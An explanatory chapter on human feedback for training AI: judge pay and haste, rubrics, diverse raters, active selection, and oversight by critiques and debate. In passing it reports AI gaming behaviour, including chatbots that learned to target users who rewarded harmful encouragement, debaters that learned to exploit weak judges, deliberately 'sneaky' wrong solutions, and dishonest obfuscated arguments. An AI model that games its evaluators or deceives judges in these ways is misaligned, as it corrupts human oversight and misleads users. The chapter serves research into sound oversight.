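Asking judges to rank more than two answers is one way to get more information for the amount they read. A judge who ranks four answers reads twice as much as one who compares two, but the ranking can convey up to 4.6 bits instead of one.

Scores matter most when the options differ greatly in value. In the earlier example from Casper and colleagues, option B, worth 10, loses 60% of comparisons to option A, worth 1, because judges recognise B's value only 40% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A a score about 0.41 higher. If a policy starts out choosing A and B equally often, training it on those scores with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ leads it to choose A 98% of the time, losing nearly all of B's much larger value.

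Numerical scores would rank B first instead. B wins most comparisons only if judges recognise its value more than half the time, but its average score beats A's when they do so more than 10% of the time. A developer could therefore fix the ranking by hiring judges who recognise B's value more often or by asking the same judges for scores, though neither would help if nobody recognised it.

Scores are hard to compare across judges, because one judge's 6 may be another's 8. A five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good" is easier to use, but Casper and colleagues warn that when common assumptions fail, the ranking learned from it can be the reverse of the true one. Another compromise is to have judges compare two options and move a slider to show how strongly they prefer one.

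Corrections and comments make better use of an expert's time, since someone who has spent two hours finding an error can explain it in a few more minutes. The developer then has to turn this feedback into something a model can learn from. Corrected answers are easier to use, because the reward model can learn to prefer them to the originals. Comments are harder, because people write imprecisely and use language differently across cultures.

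### Judges who are paid to hurry

Casper and colleagues note that developers often pay judges per example, which rewards speed. At $3 a judgement, someone who spends ten minutes on each earns $18 an hour, while someone who spends one minute earns $180. In the birthday example, the judge who does the arithmetic would earn far less per hour than the one who picks 183 because it feels right.

Hourly pay creates similar pressure if the employer sets a target time for each task. For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who produce AI training data, many of them for Mercor. Nearly all said that as projects went on, the demands grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Thousands of people tagging videos for $21 an hour lost that project and were invited to do the same job for $16. A television writer said that colleagues who admitted to exceeding the target time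 were sometimes gone the next day. When he exceeded the target himself, he switched off the time-tracking software and finished the work unpaid.

People with complaints may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so these accounts can't establish how common such treatment is, but they do describe strong reasons to stop checking early. More judgements would compensate for haste if rushed judges made different mistakes. But judges who have no time to check an answer may all rely on its length, layout and confident tone, which would make their errors systematic, and more judgements wouldn't correct those. This is an inference, not an experimental result.

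Instructions can also lead judges to make the same errors. In an example from Casper and colleagues, judges who have to pick text that satisfies certain constraints come to prefer evasive answers because those break no rules.

Developers can pay judges for accuracy instead of speed, as Wen's team did, but that requires knowing the correct verdicts. They can mix some solved problems in with the unsolved ones, but if the solved problems are easier, a judge can do well on them and still be wrong about the rest.

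Some workers save time by asking a chatbot. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West gave crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a summarising task, and estimated from their keystrokes and text that 33–46% had used a language model. That experiment is now old, and it tested writing rather than judging. More recent evidence comes from individual accounts. Data companies forbid the practice, and their employees told Dzieza that screening out AI-written work was a constant battle. One retail expert had to write requests that a model would fail to answer, and her target time fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her request unanswerable, then asked another chatbot to make the result sound more human.

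When crowd workers consult the same chatbot, the developer pays for independent human opinions and gets copies of one model's opinion, although the chatbot may well judge some tasks more accurately than a hurried worker. Suppose 10 of the 25 judges on a panel submit the same chatbot's verdict, while the other 15 are each right 60% of the time. The majority is almost always right when the chatbot is right, but is right less than 3% of the time when the chatbot is wrong, so the developer pays for 25 judgements and almost always gets the chatbot's. If the chatbot is an earlier version of the policy, it may well approve the policy's characteristic mistakes.

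### Writing the criteria once

AI companies increasingly ask experts to write rubrics for grading answers. According to Dzieza, this began when models trained on people's grades were very good at sounding smart but too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because software could check automatically whether code worked. The companies wanted similar tests for other professions, and have together paid people billions of dollars to write them.

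On one Mercor project, workers wrote a request that a user might make to a chatbot, then the ideal response, and then a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. On some projects, workers can submit only requests that the developer's current model gets wrong. Fortune (2026) describes contractors who apply rubrics themselves, for example to a model's draft of a legal brief or a financial memo.

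A rubric spreads the cost of expertise over many answers. If a lawyer spends four hours writing one at $400 an hour, it costs $1,600. If a model then uses it to grade 10,000 answers to the same request during training, the lawyer's share of the cost is 16 cents per answer. A million dollars would pay for 625 rubrics and more than six million graded answers. But those answers would cover only 625 requests, whereas 333,000 quick judgements could each cover a different one. The saving depends on whether what the policy learns from those 625 requests carries over to others.

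Rubrics also work better for listing what an answer should contain than for ruling out everything that might be wrong with it. For example, one memo on whether a tenant can break a lease might meet eight of a rubric's ten criteria and contain no errors, while another meets all ten but cites a court case that doesn't exist. The second memo scores higher unless the rubric covers invented cases. The lawyer can add that criterion after noticing the problem, but training may then favour another error that the rubric omits. Rubrics can also underrate unusual answers. A memo that finds a cheaper way out of the dispute may give the best advice and still miss half the criteria.

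Experts can't always write down the qualities they recognise. One job advertisement that Dzieza found sought specialists in the humour of young North American teenagers who could explain it in "clear, logical language". Many people can tell which of two jokes is funnier, but far fewer could write a checklist for identifying it. Judges who compare two answers don't have to explain their choice, an advantage that is lost when experts have to write a rubric instead.

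Developers use rubrics to test models as well as to train them. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing the test rubrics to designing the bar exam for lawyers. If the experts who write the training rubrics and the test rubrics overlook the same thing, a model's scores can rise on both while its work gets worse in that respect. To check for this, the developer can ask experts who haven't seen either rubric to judge the finished work as a whole, but that means paying for full expert reviews again.

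## Why is varied feedback expensive, and who is left out without it?

Developers can vary feedback by asking a wider range of people or by showing them a wider range of prompts and answers, but both make collecting feedback less efficient. People from many backgrounds disagree more, so it takes more judgements to learn what each group wants. On a limited budget, covering many prompts leaves fewer judgements for each, and the reward model could have predicted many of those judgements anyway.

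When a question has a right answer, judges with different backgrounds are less likely to share a blind spot, so a varied pool makes systematic errors easier to notice. On questions of taste or values, two people can disagree without either being wrong, and a model trained on feedback from only one of them will suit that person and not the other.

### The early judges

The first RLHF projects relied on small groups of people. According to company reports collected by Casper and colleagues, roughly half of OpenAI's judges were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. Anthropic hired a group that was 68% white from an initial pool that was 82% white. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's public collection of 169,352 comparisons came from just 115 people, an average of almost 1,500 each.

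Judges in these projects agreed 63–77% of the time. OpenAI selected judges who agreed with its researchers, which makes the data more consistent but less varied. Suppose 70% of applicants prefer blunt advice and 30% prefer gentle advice. Two random applicants would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the researchers prefer blunt advice and hire only applicants who share that preference, the judges will always agree, but they won't be any more accurate, and the model will get no feedback from the 30% who prefer gentle advice.

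Casper and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. They say the exact cause is unclear but identify this way of selecting judges as a source of bias in the data.

### When disagreement isn't a mistake

Hiring raters from the minority doesn't guarantee that the model will serve that minority. A standard reward model gives each answer one score for everybody and treats disagreement among raters as noise. As in the previous section's example, if 60% of raters prefer answer A, training can produce a policy that gives A 98% of the time. That is a good result if the other 40% misread the question, but not if they have different tastes.

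In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated which explanation is more common. They obtained the individual verdicts behind two collections of human comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose publishers had released only combined verdicts. Judges disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers left out pairs where every preference was slight.

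They then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Different preferences about answer length contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth. Errors in the answers, which some judges may have missed or taken less seriously, contributed to only 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

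Standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when judges disagreed as when they agreed. The original release of HelpSteer2 had also left out the examples with the most disagreement, so the dataset understated how much its judges disagreed.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority verdicts. Part of that gain may come from having more data, because there were 5,475 individual ratings but only 1,761 different items to take a majority verdict on.

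Preserving disagreement is the wrong policy for the birthday question, because the judges who choose 183 are mistaken. To separate mistakes from differences in taste, a developer needs several people to judge the same item and, ideally, explain their choices. With ten judges per item instead of one, the same budget covers a tenth as many items.

### Two large collections

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each person completed a survey about their background and values, then talked to several of 21 models. The researchers encouraged participants to discuss their values and topics that divide their communities. Participants rated up to four answers to their opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

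Crowd workers are concentrated in a few countries, so Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate national studies to keep those countries from dominating. They also recruited samples in the United States and Britain to match census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Even so, the participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

The models' rankings depended on who was judging. One small Llama model fell seven places when only ratings from participants in Asia were counted, and a Mistral model rose seven places when only those from Africa were. Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group picking one model for everybody. When only men chose, people who weren't men tended to be worse off. In the US sample, a panel of 100 white people chose models that suited the whole population better on average than those chosen by a representative panel of 100, but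 non-white people were worse off.

No model was most people's first choice. If American participants saw the most popular model alongside three others picked at random, they would choose it only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, asked whether the answers people see are varied enough to reveal such differences. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and personal freedom or security. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same everyday prompts. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular reasoning and personal freedom, and they matched only 41% of people's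 preferences.

This narrowness limits what any group of judges can teach a model. Suppose a grieving person wants an answer that draws on their faith, but all four answers they are shown are secular. They will choose the best secular answer, and the developer will record a preference for it. When the researchers generated four answers to a prompt independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time.

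Their remedy, asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", raised the figure to 60%. In a training test, models that learned from the usual answers barely moved towards whichever values the researchers chose. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat their original versions about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the test shows how much the choice of answers matters but not how satisfied people would be.

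The team used the same method to build Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas one person judged each prompt in PRISM and Anthropic's earlier collection. The median participant made 67 comparisons, up from 19 in PRISM. Having more comparisons from each person makes it easier to learn an individual's tastes.

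### How the numbers multiply

Learning what a whole population thinks on average is surprisingly cheap. If a share $p$ of people prefer answer A and a developer asks $n$ people at random, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For a standard error of one percentage point, $n$ has to be about 2,500. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so 2,500 people are enough for a city or for the whole world, provided the developer can sample at random.

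But that sample reveals little about small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the sample contains about 25 of its members, and the standard error for that group is ten points. To know every group's preference as precisely as the average, the developer needs 2,500 people from each:

| What the developer wants to estimate | Judgements |
|---|---:|
| One preference across the whole population | 2,500 |
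| The same preference in each of 50 groups | 125,000 |
| One preference for each of 20 kinds of prompt, in each of 50 groups | 2.5 million |
| One preference for every combination of ten yes-or-no features of a prompt, in each of 50 groups | 128 million |

At $3 a judgement, the first row costs $7,500 and the second $375,000. Ten features produce 1,024 combinations, and each further feature doubles that number.

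Accepting a standard error of five points reduces the number of judgements needed to 100 per group, or 5,000 for all 50 groups. Groups also resemble one another, so a statistical model can use data from one to improve its estimates for the rest. Asking the same people more questions helps less than asking new people. The 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment reveal a lot about 3,603 individuals, but they represent a population much less precisely than comparisons from 233,319 different people would.

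### The "alignment trilemma"

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, argue that no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at the same time. They define these terms as follows:

- *Representativeness.* Let $V_h(\pi)$ be the value that person $h$ places on a policy $\pi$, and $\hat V(\pi)$ the estimate that comes from the reward model. The policy is $\varepsilon$-representative if $\left|\mathbb{E}_h[V_h(\pi)] - \hat V(\pi)\right| \le \varepsilon$.
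- *Tractability.* The number of judgements and computing steps grows only polynomially as the problem gets larger and the demands get stricter.
- *Robustness.* With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's average value stays above a chosen minimum when something disturbs the system, such as poisoned feedback or a change in what users ask.

They claim that achieving $\varepsilon < 0.01$ and $\delta < 0.001$ for a global population takes at least on the order of

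$$\frac{\kappa\, 2^{d}}{\varepsilon^2\, n\, \delta}$$

operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of context. Each extra dimension doubles the cost, and with 50 dimensions the factor $2^d$ alone is about $10^{15}$. Real developers, they say, escape this cost by giving up representativeness.

The definition of representativeness is inadequate for the argument because it concerns only the average. Suppose 80% of people value a policy at 1 and 20% value it at 0. If a reward model correctly estimates the average as 0.8, the policy is perfectly representative by this definition, although a fifth of the population gets nothing from it. Such an average is also easy to estimate, since about 10,000 random judgements put it within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of population size.

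The exponential requirement comes from a worst-case assumption that knowing people's preferences in one context doesn't help predict their preferences in another. If 50 yes-or-no features each shift people's preferences by a fixed amount, a model has to learn only 51 numbers. If every pair of features can also interact, it has to learn 1,276. Human preferences are probably messier than that, but someone who wants polite emails is also likely to want polite letters. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case reasoning may overstate the requirement.

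Another worst-case result is that finding the policy that does best under the most damaging disturbance is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. But the paper's definition of robustness is weaker, because it requires a policy to withstand only *most* disturbances.

The paper says it proves the bound but contains no worked proof, and its limitations section describes the results as "complexity sketches". The formula also looks wrong, because $n$ is the population size elsewhere in the paper, and having it in the denominator would mean that larger populations take fewer resources to represent.

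Sahoo and colleagues put the usual number of comparisons at 1,000 to 10,000, which doesn't match published datasets either. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT, and the collections from Anthropic and Meta each contain well over 100,000 comparisons. Even PRISM, an academic project, has 27,172. All these judgements came from few people, so Sahoo and colleagues' estimate of about 1,000 people is much closer, though still too high for Anthropic, which had 115 judges.

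Sahoo and colleagues say a developer needs 10 million to 100 million samples for "true global representation". In the table above, a developer needs that many for one-point precision for 50 groups on 80 to 800 kinds of prompt. The sampling example therefore supports the claim that detailed representation is expensive, but weakens the claim that it's impossible. The cost grows this large only if the developer measures every combination separately. Sahoo and colleagues suggest focusing instead on a core set of values and on plausible disturbances.

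### Choosing which answers to show

Developers who can't afford to ask everyone about everything can try *active selection*, which means choosing the items whose judgements should teach the model most. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) gives a theoretical case in which choosing prompts at random wastes judgements. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs of responses that the reward model scores almost equally, because it is hardest to predict which response people will prefer.

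The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper in which a model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, giving 120 possible pairs. A hundred small networks each predicted which answer a judge would choose, and the system asked the judge to compare the pair on which their predictions varied most. For a question about the tone of a comment, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is informative, unlike one between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

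This system needed fewer than 20,000 judgements to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Part of the reduction came from updating the policy continuously and judging its latest answers, which helped even without active selection. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million judgements by extrapolating from fitted curves. Reported reductions from earlier methods were two- to fivefold.

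Other experiments give conflicting results about which pairs to choose. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules, using answers from 30 models. Choosing the most uncertain pairs improved the fine-tuned model's average benchmark score by 0.016, while choosing random pairs improved it by 0.046. Choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality improved it by 0.12 or more, and matched or beat other methods with as little as a sixth of the data. Comparing a good answer with a poor one apparently shows the policy more clearly what to do. For training reward models, however, random pairs did well, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to their diversity.

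*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that selecting uncertain prompts, and then the pair of answers with the largest predicted difference, had almost no benefit over random selection. Each round also took about 20 times as long. The method did prevent some collapses in the weakest model. All the models tested had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

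All three of these 2026 experiments used AI models in place of human judges. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested active selection on human judgements and found no significant improvement. In a separate test on artificial data, the reward models' uncertainty was only weakly related to their errors. Simulated judges may be easier to learn from than people, who disagree for reasons that don't appear in a reward model's input.

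Active selection also fails when a reward model is confidently wrong. Suppose 100 networks have all learned from hurried judges that 183 is the better answer to the birthday question. Their predictions hardly vary, so the system never requests more feedback on that question. The system can also miss a minority's preferences in this way if the early judges all came from the majority.

One safeguard is to choose some items at random. Suppose the model is confidently wrong about a topic that makes up 1% of prompts. Out of 10,000 judgements, pure active selection might include none on that topic. Choosing 1,000 of the items at random would include about ten. If a knowledgeable judge contradicts the model in eight of the ten, the developer has good reason to investigate. But this uses a tenth of the judgements, and it won't expose the error if the new judges share the old judges' mistake.

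### More than one average judge

Developers can model several groups or allow for *hidden context* instead of fitting one score for everybody. Hidden context is anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the judge's religion if the developer doesn't record it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models were better than single-score models at distinguishing pairs of answers that divided judges from pairs on which judges agreed. The improvement was 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such a model to identify divisive pairs, then stop training the policy to take a side on them or have it ask the user what they want.

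Other methods try to serve particular groups. MaxMin-RLHF, which Sahoo and colleagues describe, models a mixture of user groups and trains the policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) instead aims to make a model's answers vary in the same proportions as the population's values. It also describes an earlier approach in which separate models imitate different communities and another model combines their answers.

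These aims can conflict. Suppose 60% of users want answer A, 40% want answer B, and nobody is satisfied with the other answer:

| What the policy does | A's supporters satisfied | B's supporters satisfied | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always gives A | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Gives A 60% of the time, like the population | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Does its best for the worse-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
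| Finds out what each user wants | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Treating the two groups more equally lowers average satisfaction unless the policy has information about which group the user belongs to. An answer acceptable to both groups could avoid the conflict, but only if someone thinks to write it and shows it to the judges.

Identifying the groups is difficult too. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that choices between two options can't reveal a mixture of different preferences without additional context. If each person chooses once and 60% choose A, there could be two groups with firm tastes, or one group of people who each choose A 60% of the time. Asking everyone again would help tell these cases apart, but it would double the number of judgements. People with firm tastes would repeat their choice, while people in the single group would do so only 52% of the time.

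Demographic labels are an imperfect guide to people's views. In the study by Ali and colleagues, people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning agreed only modestly about toxicity, scoring 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting the models to adopt a group's perspective wasn't enough to fix this.

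Learning each user's preferences individually avoids these labels, but it creates an opportunity for gaming. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to target the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement. A developer who personalises a model therefore has to decide which preferences it should follow. A user's preference for shorter answers is a good reason to shorten them, but the model shouldn't say that 183 is correct just because the user wants to hear it.

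## Can AI help people judge work they could not judge alone?

Developers can hire more judges, or more expert or varied ones, but for some work nobody they could hire can tell good from bad in the time available. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of an AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments. People can't usefully grade such a report if they don't understand the science or its implications, so the speaker wants AI to help them. Researchers have proposed three main ways for AI to do this: critiques, debate and decomposition.

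### One report, three ways to check it

Suppose a city asks a model whether free bus travel for teenagers has improved school attendance. The model writes a 200-page report that wrongly concludes it has, because recorded attendance rose from 87.4% to 92% after the scheme began. The rise came entirely from a change in how the schools counted pupils who had moved away. In the first year, the schools counted 50 such pupils, out of 1,000, as absent every day. In the second year, they left such pupils out of the figures. The pupils who stayed attended 92% of the time in both years. The two counting rules are in footnotes 140 pages apart, and the councillor who has to judge the report is unlikely to compare them.

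With critiques, a second model reads the report and lists its flaws, such as footnotes on pages 31 and 171 that treat departed pupils differently. The councillor checks those two pages, confirms the flaw and rejects the conclusion without reading the rest. This works if the critic finds the flaws that matter and people can confirm flaws they would never have found themselves. If the critic lists no flaws, the councillor learns much less, because the critic may have missed something.

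Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models take opposite sides, and a judge picks the winner. In the councillor's case, one model argues that the scheme raised attendance, and the other points to the two counting rules. The first replies that only a few pupils moved away. The second answers that they were 5% of the total, enough to explain the whole rise, and shows the calculation. The councillor then only has to check the arithmetic. Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If so, a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth.

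Debate can, in theory, greatly extend what a limited judge can check. For a problem in NP, a fast checker $V$ needs a single certificate. In a debate, the two sides take turns, and the first side is right if it has a winning move whatever the other side replies:

$$x \in L \iff \exists w_1\, \forall w_2\, \exists w_3 \cdots\; V(x, w_1, w_2, \dots, w_k) = 1.$$

Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists think this class is much larger than NP. The proof assumes that the judge $V$ never makes a mistake, which is a demanding standard for a human.

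Decomposition divides the judging into parts. One person checks whether the report covers the right schools, another whether the schools counted pupils the same way in both years, and a third whether the arithmetic is correct. Nobody has to understand all 200 pages. This works only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, they include everything that matters, and someone can combine the answers. If nobody thinks to ask about the counting rules, every checker can be right about their own part and still miss the error.

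### Early experiments, 2020–2024

Researchers usually test these methods by comparing the answers non-experts reach with a model's help to those of experts. Ajeya Cotra called this arrangement "sandwiching" in 2021, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Leike pointed out in his 2024 talk that the arrangement is limited because eventually there will be no better-informed people to provide the answers.

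In a 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions outside their expertise and questions about passages too long to read in the time allowed. They did substantially better than either the assistant alone or unassisted people. This was encouraging for such a simple method, although nobody had trained the assistant to win the participants' approval on those questions.

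OpenAI tried critiques on a harder task, finding bugs in code. Trainers took ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, inserted a bug in each and recorded what it was. OpenAI then used RLHF to train a critic to point out flaws. According to Leike, the critic missed far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but it had trained on bugs of the same kind. In a more demanding test, people had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. Those with the critic's help were more accurate on average, but the difference could have been due to chance, and Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, which can lead a judge who can't tell real flaws from invented ones to reject good work.

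In the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people had found more planted flaws with a model's criticisms, but still fewer than half.

Another OpenAI project trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check. An honest model tried to solve school maths problems correctly, a "sneaky" one tried to produce convincing wrong solutions, and a small verifier tried to tell them apart. As this training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions more accurately and quickly. When OpenAI trained a model only for correct answers, people became worse at judging its solutions. The trade-off was that the honest model solved considerably fewer problems than Leike thought it could have.

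Early results on debate were mixed. Short debates didn't help people answer questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024 with debaters who could read the passage and judges who could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. That same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Much of the gain in Khan's experiment may therefore have come from telling judges what was in a text they couldn't see, which would not help a councillor who has the report but can't find the error in it.

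*Debate update*, a 2020 report on an earlier set of trials with people as both judges and debaters, found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check ten. The judge has a 1% chance of checking the bad step. If the honest debater can't find it either, they can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a sound argument of the same length. The researchers had no solution to this problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

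### When does a critic help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a mixture of critique and debate in which AI models played every role. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for it. Another copy of that model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, other judges were given only the proposer's solution and argument.

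The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's score on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge did its own check, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
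| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The results in the last two rows are indistinguishable from no effect.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But their explanation is consistent with Dissanayake and colleagues' study of programmers, in which vague checks rarely exposed a defect and specific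 ones often did.

Where critics helped, they mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges wrongly rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This reduction matters most in training, where false positives reward mistakes. When the critics erred, they mostly failed to object, rather than inventing flaws as OpenAI's 2024 critic did.

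A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and judges who also saw further rounds of rebuttal reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second model that proposed and defended its own solution did not produce the same benefit. For the bus report, this suggests getting one independent critique and making sure the councillor opens both pages. However, a computer could check the answers to all these tasks, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for work without such clear answers.

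### People as judges of a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and then chose again.

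Participants' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate. Other participants questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, which was false in half the sessions. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Carro and colleagues treat this second setup as a stand-in for RLHF, where the judge hears only the model's case for its own answer.

A score of 58% is not far above the 50% that people would get by guessing. With about 100 people in each condition, the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The evidence that debate corrects some false beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works better than a single adviser, and neither result shows that people can judge difficult work reliably.

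Developers could make such judgements more accurate by using only the confident ones. Across all of Carro and colleagues' participants who had read a debate about the statement they were judging, 61% were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but they made up only 28% of the total. Combining independent votes also helped, with the accuracy of group decisions rising from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate with other participants brought no further improvement.

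One might expect a judge to do better with a chance to check a few facts. In a small experiment with AI judges, *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the opposite happened. The debaters argued about invented countries and could read a page-long description of each. The judge couldn't, but could ask another model whether the description supported particular claims. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

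| Questions the judge could ask | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The smaller judge often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion. A councillor might likewise confirm the report's statement that the bus scheme began in September and then be more willing to believe the attendance figures. The larger judge more often received a misleading "no" about something the honest debater said, partly because of how the experimenter designed the answering model. The judges were old models, and only 39 debates allowed 20 questions, so the exact rates matter less than how the checks misled the judges.

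### What happens as the gap grows?

An AI critic helps only if it is better than the judge and the judge can check its claims. As models improve, the first condition becomes easier to meet and the second becomes harder. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues similarly found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The researchers had models of different strengths play four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden weaknesses in code. They report that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but that success fell in every game as the overseen model got stronger. Making each step smaller helps only up to a point, because it requires more steps. If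 each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chain succeeds only about 60% of the time.

In the experiments described so far, nobody trained the debaters on those judges' verdicts. Such training adds another difficulty, because a debater trained to win will learn whatever persuades the judge, just as a policy in ordinary RLHF does. An opponent can expose some misleading arguments, but only if it notices them and the judge believes its objection. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026. In one, training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking than standard AI feedback. An opponent can therefore make a judge harder to exploit, but debaters are still rewarded when they succeed in exploiting it.

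### Putting the parts back together

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these methods, in their current form, can handle the safety assessments that an automated research programme would need. Some parts of such an assessment remain fuzzy even after it is split into smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether this is true of alignment research.

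Their second objection applies even if people judge every part correctly. In a logical argument, the parts are easy to combine, because the conclusion follows if every step is valid. A safety assessment weighs pieces of evidence that each change the probability of a conclusion $H$. Written with odds, the correct way to combine pieces $E_1, \dots, E_n$ is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\neg H \mid E_1,\dots,E_n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(E_i \mid H, E_1,\dots,E_{i-1})}{P(E_i \mid \neg H, E_1,\dots,E_{i-1})}.$$

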